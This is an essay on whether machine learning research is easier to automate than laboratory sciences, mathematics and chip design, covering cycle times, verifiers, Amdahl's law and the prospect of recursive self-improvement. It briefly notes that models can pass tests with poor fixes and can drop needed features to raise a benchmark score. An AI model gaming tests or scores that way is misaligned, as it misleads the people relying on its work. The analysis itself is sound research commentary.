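# Is machine learning research easier to automate than other sciences?

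## What machine learning researchers do, and the claim about automating it

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build, train, test and run AI models, and do the engineering this requires. Nearly all of this work happens at a computer. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, writes the code, runs it and studies the outcome. AI agents can now do parts of this work. These are AI models that complete a task by taking many steps on a computer, such as writing and running code. Many people in the field expect agents to take over machine learning research before chemistry, medicine or economics. Others reply that agents are taking over the part of the job that was always going to be easy to automate, and that the rest will take much longer.

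Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divide the job between two roles. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which projects get compute, the processing capacity that goes into experiments, training and running models. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, hunt for bugs and assemble datasets. The same person often does some of both, and there is little good data on what the work consists of. (Their subject, "AI R&D", is also somewhat wider than machine learning research, since it takes in the design and manufacture of better chips.)

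### One project, from question to full scale

Suppose a researcher wants a better learning-rate schedule for a small language model. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which are set during a training run. The computer feeds the model some text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and the schedule sets how the learning rate changes over the run.

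To choose a question, the researcher looks at what others do. The cosine schedule was once the standard, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), and large projects have lately moved to a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, the cosine schedule gives step k of a run of K steps the learning rate

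η(k) = η_max × [ (1 + ρ)/2 + (1 − ρ)/2 × cos( π(k − 1)/(K − 1) ) ]

where η_max is the peak rate and ρ is the fraction of it that remains at the end. At the first step the cosine equals 1 and the rate is η_max; at the last step the cosine equals −1 and the rate is ρ × η_max. People usually set ρ to 0.1, as *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) notes. Why stop at a tenth of the peak, though, and not go all the way to zero?

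To test this, the researcher designs a schedule that falls in a straight line from the peak to zero, η(k) = η_max × (K − k)/(K − 1). She also has to design the comparison, and such projects tend to go wrong there. A schedule that ends at zero may work best with a higher peak than one that ends at a tenth of its peak, so she has to find the best peak for each schedule. Otherwise the experiment will measure the effect of the choice of peak instead of the shape of the curve. Everything else has to stay fixed. In the tests of *SOLAR* (2026), a new learning-rate scheduler, every competing schedule ran in the same codebase with the same data, model, batch size, sequence length and optimizer (the rule that turns measured error into nudges).

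Writing the code is quick here, since the new schedule takes a few lines and the surrounding program already exists. Running it may only require starting the program and waiting. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that in large experiments, someone also has to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in during the run.

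Then come the results. The first number to read is the loss, which says how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. For a language model it is normally

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over n tokens. In one test in *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), a model with a constant learning rate reached a loss of 3.308 and the same model with cosine decay reached 3.218. Converted back into probabilities (e to the power −L), the typical chance given to the right token rose from about 3.7% to 4.0%. The second thing to read is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In this case the two disagreed: the model with the worse loss did slightly better on the benchmarks. The experimenters adopted cosine decay anyway, largely because it gave the lowest loss. Someone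 else could have defended a rerun.

Even in a project this small, a researcher must therefore use judgement to decide whether to repeat the run, try the change on another model, or drop it. A record in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows why trying a second model is useful. Changing the final stretch of the learning-rate decay improved all 15 runs on the training recipe of OLMo-3, an open language model, and 3 of 4 runs on that of Qwen3, but only 1 of 8 on that of Marin. According to the record, this is because Marin's recipe already lowers the rate to zero and so had nothing to gain from the change. This explanation fits the counts, but these runs don't test it independently because they are also the evidence cited for it.

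The researcher then tests the change at larger scale. So far she has run proxy experiments, which are small experiments whose results she takes to predict what would happen at full size. The published evidence for this change is good. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), straight-line decay to zero did best across several model sizes and datasets when each schedule had its best peak and the training length was near the most efficient for the compute used. A model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss with decay to zero after 80 tokens of text per parameter (about 49 billion tokens) than with straight-line decay to a tenth of the peak after 200 tokens per parameter (about 122 billion), using 60% fewer tokens. Straight-line decay was only slightly better than a cosine curve that also ends at zero, which suggests that reaching zero matters more than the shape of the descent.

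These results may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. Methods exist for carrying settings from small models to big ones, and *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model built with one of them. But the constant-rate phase of a large run often lasts weeks or months, so nobody tries ten schedules at that size. Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. One of the AI company researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) observed that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might have done nothing for GPT-2. If so, a careful researcher with a small model would have rejected it.

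### The claim and the two objections

The claim that this kind of work is unusually easy to automate bundles four features, each of which could hold without the others.

1. The work has no physical step. Nobody in the schedule project handles a sample or builds an apparatus; the processors are physical, but they are already installed and they serve every experiment alike.
2. The researcher works in code, which is also what agents write.
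3. The cycle time is short. Cycle time is the time from deciding on an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one.
4. A program can score the results. Such a program is a verifier, a procedure that scores or rejects a proposed result without human judgement.

Historians don't need a laboratory either, but no program can score an account of the French Revolution. So it matters which of the four an argument relies on. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation across the sciences, ranks fields on a scale from wholly human to wholly autonomous research. It puts the "computational and formal sciences" highest because their materials are digital, can be run and rerun, and give quick feedback. This supports the general idea that such fields are easier to automate, but not quite the claim about machine learning, because the category also includes mathematics and other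 fields whose work is done on computers. The survey also places no field, including machine learning, at the level where AI leads the research and people assist.

One of two recurring objections is that only small experiments have the short cycle, while the largest training runs are slow and very expensive. Most of the five researchers in the Forethought interviews, held in March 2024, said that once thinking becomes abundant, the main limit on progress would be how long experiments take to run. They also said that coding time usually holds back the small experiments, so an agent that codes fast would help with those and much less with the big ones.

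The other objection is that researchers can use the loss to tell whether one schedule beats another, but not whether schedules were worth studying or whether the month would have been better spent on the training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, makes this distinction among existing tests of AI researchers. Tests of execution have an objective check, whereas novelty and interestingness have "no clean oracle", and the people who build tests for them use human ratings, language models as judges, or measures of overlap with the literature. Research judgement, or research taste, is skill at choosing questions and experiments, dropping failing lines of work and knowing when the evidence is sufficient. An agent may have this skill without anyone being able to verify it, so the objection applies more directly to training and testing agents than to the limits of what they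 could do.

### How many experiments fit in a year

The effect of a shorter cycle is easy to calculate, at least for the number of experiments:

N = p × T / t

In the formula N = pT/t, N is the number of experiments completed, p is the number that can run at once, T is the time available and t is the time each cycle takes. Suppose a made-up team has 8 parallel slots that are always in use and a cycle time of 12 hours. In a year of 8,760 hours, it completes 8 × 8,760 / 12 = 5,840 experiments. If each experiment is instead a full-scale run that occupies the whole cluster for three months, p is 1 and the team can complete only four a year.

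The fraction T/t is the number of successive rounds of experiments, which is 730 for this team. More compute provides more slots, and so more experiments per round, but it doesn't add rounds. A researcher who must see one result before designing the next experiment therefore benefits only from a smaller t.

An agent shortens only part of t. Suppose 6 of the 12 hours go into planning, coding and reading results, and 6 into the run. If an agent cuts the first part to half an hour, t falls to 6.5 hours and N rises to about 10,800, or 1.85 times as many. Even an infinitely fast agent could at most double the original N unless it also shortened the runs. N also doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running. A team that avoids bugs and picks better tests can learn more from fewer experiments.

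### How the claim developed

The idea that machines might design better machines goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good in the 1960s. The version that singles out machine learning research for its working conditions was popularized largely by Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he grants that robotics is hard and that biology needs laboratory work and human trials, but argues that this doesn't matter because AI only has to automate AI research, a job that "can be done fully virtually". He describes the job as reading the literature, having ideas, implementing experiments, interpreting them and repeating. He adds that some of the great advances were trivially simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. But a change that takes one line to write may have taken years to find, so the simplicity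 of the code is little evidence of how hard the idea was to discover.

Aschenbrenner calls limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same compute by catching bugs beforehand and running only the informative experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that such care alone could cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. These figures are estimates from conversation. He also reports a good counterargument from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if more research effort helps so much.

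Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson shifted the question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which speed it up further. By February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball was asking readers of *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* to take substantial automation as given. He lists the beliefs this requires, including that much of the research reduces to software engineering, and calls them reasonable before turning to the consequences. Ball assumes what Aschenbrenner had argued for. The second objection is to his premise about software engineering.

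The CSET report gives the best view of how experts divide. It draws on a closed meeting of a day and a half in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. According to Toner and colleagues, participants broadly agreed that runaway acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now, and the report finds that the leading companies already use AI in their research and use it more with each new model. Participants disagreed about where this leads, and the report sorts the expectations into four models:

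| Model | What AI automates | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | An ever larger share, finally everything | Gains compound and progress keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | An ever larger share | Returns are too small to compound; capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities only | The activities left to people set the pace |
| Expanding pie | Some activities, while new ones appear | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

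Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science for calculating how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it is sped up. If agents reduced 70% of the working time to nothing and the other 30% stayed the same, the whole process would go 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast.

More evidence may not settle the question soon, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When agents take over more tasks, one side expects the remaining tasks to follow. The other side replies that the tasks taken over were unusually easy to delimit, describe and assess. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the four features belong to machine learning research as a whole or only to the part that agents have taken over so far.

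### Amenable, automated, explosive

People often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that machine learning research is suited to automation, which one can assess by looking at the steps of a project. The second is that companies have already automated it. Testing that claim requires data on what agents do at those companies and how much checking people still do. Chan and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and may not reflect real use. The third is a forecast that automating the research would make progress explosive. This could be wrong even if the first two are true, as in the fizzle model, where research is highly automated but capabilities still level off.

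The first statement matters in practice even to someone who doubts the forecast. Most technologies spread slowly because they have to pass through institutions that did not build them. A hospital that wants to use an AI model for diagnosis has to deal with regulators, insurers and its own staff. An AI company depends on outsiders for chips and electricity, but it doesn't need their permission to change how its own researchers work, for example by having an agent test learning-rate schedules. Its researchers often have the new model before the public does, and they know which tasks suit it. One company employee told the CSET workshop that he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have built by hand. Ball expects the automation to happen almost entirely out of public view, and Toner and colleagues think research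 inside the companies could become highly automated well before the effects show anywhere else.

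## Where other sciences have to wait, and which do not

People who call machine learning research unusually easy to automate are mostly comparing it with laboratory sciences. Aschenbrenner compared it with biology, which involves bench work and human trials. That comparison favors the claim, because a biologist who wants to know whether a compound kills tumor cells must first grow the cells. Mathematicians have no such wait, so machine learning research could be easier to automate than biology but not easier than mathematics.

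### Steps that nobody can hurry

In cell biology, much of the waiting is for growth. Many human cell lines divide about once a day in a dish, so a biologist who has one million cells and needs a hundred million must wait for log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, which takes most of a week. She can fill more dishes, but she can't make the cells divide twice as fast without changing what she meant to study.

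A drug trial has to wait for recruitment and then for follow-up. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and its hospitals can enroll 25 a month. Enrollment takes two years. If the trial measures how many patients are alive three years after treatment, it takes five years in total. Doubling the number of hospitals would cut that to four years, but nothing can cut it below three, because each patient has to be followed for three years. Researchers can measure something quicker, such as whether tumors shrink, but then they have to trust that shrinkage predicts survival. Machine learning researchers take the same kind of risk with a proxy experiment.

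Materials scientists have to wait for slow physical processes. To make a ceramic from mixed powders, a chemist keeps them in a furnace until atoms have moved between the grains, which can take hours or days. Finding out whether the material lasts takes longer. Engineers often speed this up by testing at high temperature, assuming that heat only hastens the failure that would have happened anyway. An ecologist who studies how a meadow responds to drought gets one growing season a year. Studying more plots gives her more data from that season but doesn't shorten the wait for the next.

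In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or even weeks. Animal experiments can take months or more, he writes, and experiments on people often take years, or decades for long-term outcomes. These are a practitioner's rough estimates, but they differ so much that an error of a factor of two would hardly matter.

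The number of successive rounds in a year, T/t, varies widely across these ranges. A biologist whose cell cultures take a week gets 365/7, or about 52, rounds a year. A clinical researcher whose trial takes five years gets 1/5, or 0.2. The made-up machine learning team with its 12-hour cycle had 730.

Biology does better on the total number of experiments, N = pT/t. A common laboratory plate has 96 wells, so a robot that handles eight plates at a time runs p = 768 experiments at once. With weekly rounds, N is 768 × 52 = 39,936 results a year, almost seven times the machine learning team's 5,840. Biologists with good equipment can run enough experiments in a year, but too few rounds of them.

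Waiting is only one of the limits on Amodei's list. He names five things that can hold research back however intelligent the researcher is:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and other people;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them;
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict;
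- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

Machine learning research doesn't need a laboratory, but it still involves waiting. Amodei counts hardware and even existing software among the things that run at their own speed, and a training run that takes months is another example.

Amodei thinks biology could still speed up. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living systems, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and he thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that they come from skill rather than from searching until someone gets lucky. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems,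 since the 1980s, but he says it took another 25 years for people to realize it could be used to edit genes.

If Amodei is right, counting rounds underestimates what AI could do for biology, because the idea was often what was missing. But the CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. During those 25 years biologists also worked out by experiment what the system does and which of its parts cut DNA, and an idea is easier to have once those facts are known. A gene-editing treatment also has to be tested in cell cultures, animals and patients, like any other treatment. Amodei accepts much of this. He expects the other limits to slow AI heavily at first and AI to find ways around them over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

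### What a robot shortens

Machines can run laboratories too. The best-known attempt is A-Lab, a materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and take X-ray measurements of the product. Software then identifies the compound from the X-ray pattern, and if the recipe failed, an algorithm proposes another. A-Lab was given 58 target compounds, most of which calculations had predicted to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports that it made 41 of them in 17 days of continuous operation, attempting an average of 3.4 targets a day.

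Critics disputed A-Lab's discoveries, though not its speed. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Much of the problem was disorder, in which two similar metals share the same positions in a crystal at random. This is common in real materials, but the calculations had assumed that each kind of atom keeps to its own positions. Ordered and disordered versions of a material can give very similar X-ray patterns, and chemists already knew many of the disordered versions. On this account, the robots had often made a known compound that the software labeled as new.

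If the critics are right, A-Lab still showed that robots can carry out syntheses day and night, but it lacked a reliable way to verify what they had made. A faster furnace wouldn't have helped, because a laboratory that makes three compounds a day and misidentifies them is arguably worse than a chemist who makes one a week and identifies it correctly.

In a result from February 2026, the choice of experiment avoided both the wait and the ambiguous measurement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This technique uses cells' protein-making machinery in a test tube, without the living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. The test protein glows, so an instrument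 could read the yield from the brightness. Over six rounds they tried more than 36,000 mixtures, and OpenAI reported a production cost about 40% below the previous best.

That is roughly 6,000 mixtures per round. The robots raised p enormously, but GPT-5 had only six sets of results to learn from. The experiment also suited automation because it had no cells that needed to grow. Amodei has this sort of workaround in mind, and it works for questions about chemical mixtures. It doesn't help show how a living cell responds to a drug, let alone answer questions about a patient.

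The more of a research cycle is spent waiting, the less it speeds up when the other steps are automated. Suppose a cell experiment takes ten days: one for planning, two for handling and seven for growth. If an agent and a robot cut the first three days to half a day, the cycle falls to 7.5 days and the biologist can run 1.33 times as many rounds. Even if planning and handling took no time, she could run only 10/7, or 1.43, times as many. In the machine learning example, where the run took half the cycle, the limit was 2. The larger difference between the fields is that machine learning researchers can shorten the wait itself. They can buy faster processors, make the training program more efficient or test on a smaller model, while a biologist has very little control over how fast a human cell divides.

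### The enzyme that Claude found

Some biology consists of searching through existing data, and there agents can work at the speed of a computer. Anthropic reported such a case on September 23, 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The company introduced a biology laboratory it had set up that spring and said that Claude had made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists.

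According to company figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and narrowed these down to 20 worth a closer look, a task that would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a string of short repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats sit next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unidentified protein, in an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

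Nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and early results suggest the system might be programmable, like CRISPR. Other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic announced it. If the search would have taken an expert two months, and finding the function would take another two years in the laboratory, cutting the search to a day would shorten the project from 26 months to about 24.

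The agents also depended on other scientists, who had collected the organisms and read their DNA in laboratories. Without that work, there would have been no database to search. The agents may also have relied more directly on another team's research. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work.

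The discovery took longer than 21 hours, whether or not Claude drew on that research. Any measure of its speed has to include the years spent producing the sequences, possibly the Copenhagen team's research, and the laboratory work still needed to show what the enzymes are for.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and they can verify their results more reliably than most scientists can. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as m = 2a and n = 2b, shows that m + n = 2(a + b), and names the rule that justifies each step. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems already proved, and rejects it otherwise. Many of those theorems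 come from a shared library called Mathlib.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family settles one of the problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them.

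Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and the rest were ordinary written arguments. The coverage seems to have been uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialty. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he said that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal check.

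A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. The company revised fourteen more to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign, so these withdrawals are weak evidence against automating mathematics. But even a perfect checker is little use until somebody translates the argument into a form it can check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), but he worries about the more than half that the proof checker Lean has not checked.

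Translation need not take long. A month earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, developing the solution took about 88 hours and formalizing and verifying it took 17, or 16% of the total. At 105 hours each, about 83 such problems could be solved one after another in a year.

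The Navier–Stokes case also showed that Lean can check a proof written in code but not whether it matches the proof in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. So the theorem probably holds, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn how the proof works are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

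### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence for mathematics came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function outside a known, uninteresting set has a real part of 1/2. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with a four-page note and no conventional paper.

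Within a day, the two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed a joint statement certifying the proof, which at 17 million lines was too long for any referee to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran several independent proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let a false proof through all of them. They ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

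Lean's kernel would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, so the reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the Riemann hypothesis already defined in Mathlib. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules himself and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verified work also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, though only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

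International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the timeline in Alpöge's note runs through October and ends on November 16, although he also describes months of work with Claude. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude then made technical advances in areas he says he has not mastered, including higher-rank automorphic forms.

Acceptance has been slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December it had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its president pointed out that the rules were written before such AI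 existed. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was delighted that the problem had been solved but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

How much of mathematics the checker covers depends on whether the goal is true theorems or understanding. Claude and Lean delivered a true theorem within months, and anyone can build on it immediately without waiting for the prize committee. But if the goal is understanding, the work has barely begun. Machine learning researchers are in an easier position because they routinely adopt methods that nobody can fully explain, and a company that wants a better model can use one without knowing why it works.

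### Chip design

Chip designers also write code to describe circuits. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had improved the circuits of AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimized heavily, by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The model rewrote the code, then used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to check that each rewritten block still behaved like the original and to estimate the effect on the combined measure. AMD had already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

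OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. The year is the company's own estimate of how long the same gains would otherwise have taken, and "up to 14%" is the best case, not an average. The checks on behavior are much harder to dispute, because they test only whether a block matches its predecessor.

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, and the scoring shows why a designer needs more than one number. The models had to raise throughput, the number of instructions a processor completes per second:

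throughput = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

A redesign that raises the first factor by 20% and lowers the second by 25% makes the processor slower, because throughput falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 of the original. Designs scored zero if they failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area. All five models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they tried to improve the existing one. OpenAI suggests this is partly because a model that starts afresh can leave out features such as performance counters, which a real product needs but which do little for the score.

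After the code is finished, a factory has to make the chip. OpenAI began using models on the design of its own chip, Jalapeño, in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that engineering samples were running real workloads by June 2026, and that OpenAI expected small deployments around the end of that year and a wider rollout in 2027. The whole process takes about two years, and only part of that is design work an agent could shorten. The finished chip confirmed the savings the models had found, including a reduction of about 13% in the circuit area of one major unit.

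Chip design resembles machine learning more closely than mathematics does. In both, an agent can try many versions cheaply on a computer, but the final test is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Chip designers can at least use their tools to verify that a rewritten circuit behaves correctly before anyone makes it, whereas machine learning researchers can't be sure from a small training run that a large one will work.

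### Six fields on the four features

The table compares the fields on the four features behind the claim. The entries are rough judgements about typical work, and each field has exceptions. For example, cell-free protein synthesis has a shorter cycle than most biology.

| Field | No physical step | Work in code | Short cycle | A program can score results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Yes | Yes | Partly: small experiments, but not the largest runs | Partly: loss and benchmarks, but not the value of a question |
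| Mathematics | Yes | Partly: Lean proofs are code, most proofs are prose | Yes, with current AI models | Yes for formal proofs, but not for their importance |
| Chip design | Partly: none until manufacture | Yes | Partly: simulation, but not finished chips | Mostly: behavior exactly, power and speed by estimate |
| Materials science | No | Partly: predictions and analysis | Partly: often hours or days, longer for durability | Partly: software can misread the measurements |
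| Cell biology | No | Partly: analysis and data searches | No: often days or weeks | Partly: instruments count, people interpret |
| Drug development | No | Partly: molecule design and analysis | No: often years in human trials | Partly: a trial can fix its measure of success in advance |

Field ecology would come out much like drug development, with seasons in place of follow-up.

Machine learning research is easier to automate than the bench sciences, mainly because of the first and third columns. Robots have removed much of the handling from some experiments and can run thousands side by side, but experiments still have to wait for growth, follow-up and seasons. The advantage is largest over drug development and smallest over the parts of materials science and biochemistry where a reaction takes hours and an instrument can read the result. It is also more an advantage in the pace of research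 than in its intellectual difficulty. If Amodei is right that biology has mostly lacked ideas, agents could matter a great deal there even if they still have to wait for cells to grow.

Machine learning research is not easier to automate than mathematics. Mathematics has no physical step either, its research cycle with current models is short even for famous problems, and a proof checker is stricter than any loss or benchmark. Machine learning is more convenient to work with because nearly everything in it is already code, and its loss shows partial progress, while a proof checker only accepts or rejects. These advantages don't set it apart, and *AutoResearch AI* had reason to put the computational and formal sciences together in the top category of its scale. Mathematicians also don't have to check whether a theorem still holds at a thousand times the scale, as machine learning researchers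 must with their results.

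## Research work that is done in code

A researcher who tests a new learning-rate schedule types instructions, edits a program, starts a run and reads numbers from a log file. All of this is done in text, which language models can take in and produce. An agent can use the same tools as the researcher, and the files contain most of the information it needs. Other desk work depends more on information that isn't in files, such as what a customer tells a sales manager over lunch.

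Programmers have also published an enormous amount of code, often with tests, bug reports and discussion of each change. AI companies train their models on this material along with other text from the internet. Published bug fixes are especially useful for training because they include the report of the problem, the faulty code and the fix. Lawyers publish contracts too, but rarely the drafts or the reasons for each change.

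The bigger advantage may be that a computer can run code and check whether it works. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and making the behavior that succeeded more likely.

### From a test to a better model

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. The training loop goes like this:

1. Engineers take a bug that someone has already fixed, restore the code to its earlier state, and keep the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.
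2. The model receives the bug report and the code, without the tests, and makes several attempts, each in a separate copy. In each attempt it reads files, edits them and runs programs until it stops.
3. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward r, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In a common method, the advantage of attempt i is A_i = r_i − r̄, where r̄ is the group's average reward.
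5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters in the direction Σ A_i × ∇ ln π(y_i). Here π(y_i) is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in attempt i, and ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises its logarithm fastest. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
6. The loop starts again with another bug and goes on through many thousands of them.

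If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward r̄ is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to show the model a good fix or explain what was wrong with the bad ones.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. A model that solves a task 25% of the time will get at least one success and one failure in eight attempts about 90% of the time. If it solves the task only 1% of the time, that falls to about 8%. So the loop works best on tasks the model can already do sometimes. Long research tasks suit it poorly, because the model rarely succeeds and each attempt can take hours.

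The model must also be able to start the same task over. A program can restore a codebase in seconds, but a negotiation with a landlord can't be reset, because the first attempt changes the landlord's mood. However, tests check only what their author thought of, so a model can pass them with a poor fix.

Much of machine learning research fits this loop reasonably well. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), an essay on automation inside AI companies, lists research tasks for which companies could generate plenty of examples and rewards, including turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small problems with them, checking code for bugs, and watching runs for trouble. According to the essay, ideas are harder to train for because evidence of whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. In the schedule project, a test can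 check in a second that the learning rate reaches zero at the last step, but finding out whether the schedule was worth trying may take weeks of runs.

### How much of the research is code

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities what their work consisted of and which parts AI might take over. They said forming hypotheses and planning were vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging, also vital, were slow. Engineering remained a core part of the work even for those who had moved into planning and management.

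All eight researchers expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about the pace. Two thought agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their own current work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

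Owen also asked what it would mean if agents could pass two tests then in development. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other, with a version that makes fewer comparisons, then retrain and evaluate the model. The other was to fix a timing bug in code for graphics processors. Six of the eight thought an agent that could do such tasks would automate a substantial share of their hours. One estimated 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

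By Amdahl's law, removing 60% of the time makes the work 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). Removing three days from a project of 120 working days makes it only about 1.03 times as fast. Both researchers could be right about their own projects, which is a good reason not to treat coding as a single task that matters equally in every project.

One of Owen's researchers also worried about reliability. If an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the cause could be the method itself or a mistake the agent made in the code. A researcher who can't tell which has to check the code herself, and loses much of the time the agent saved her.

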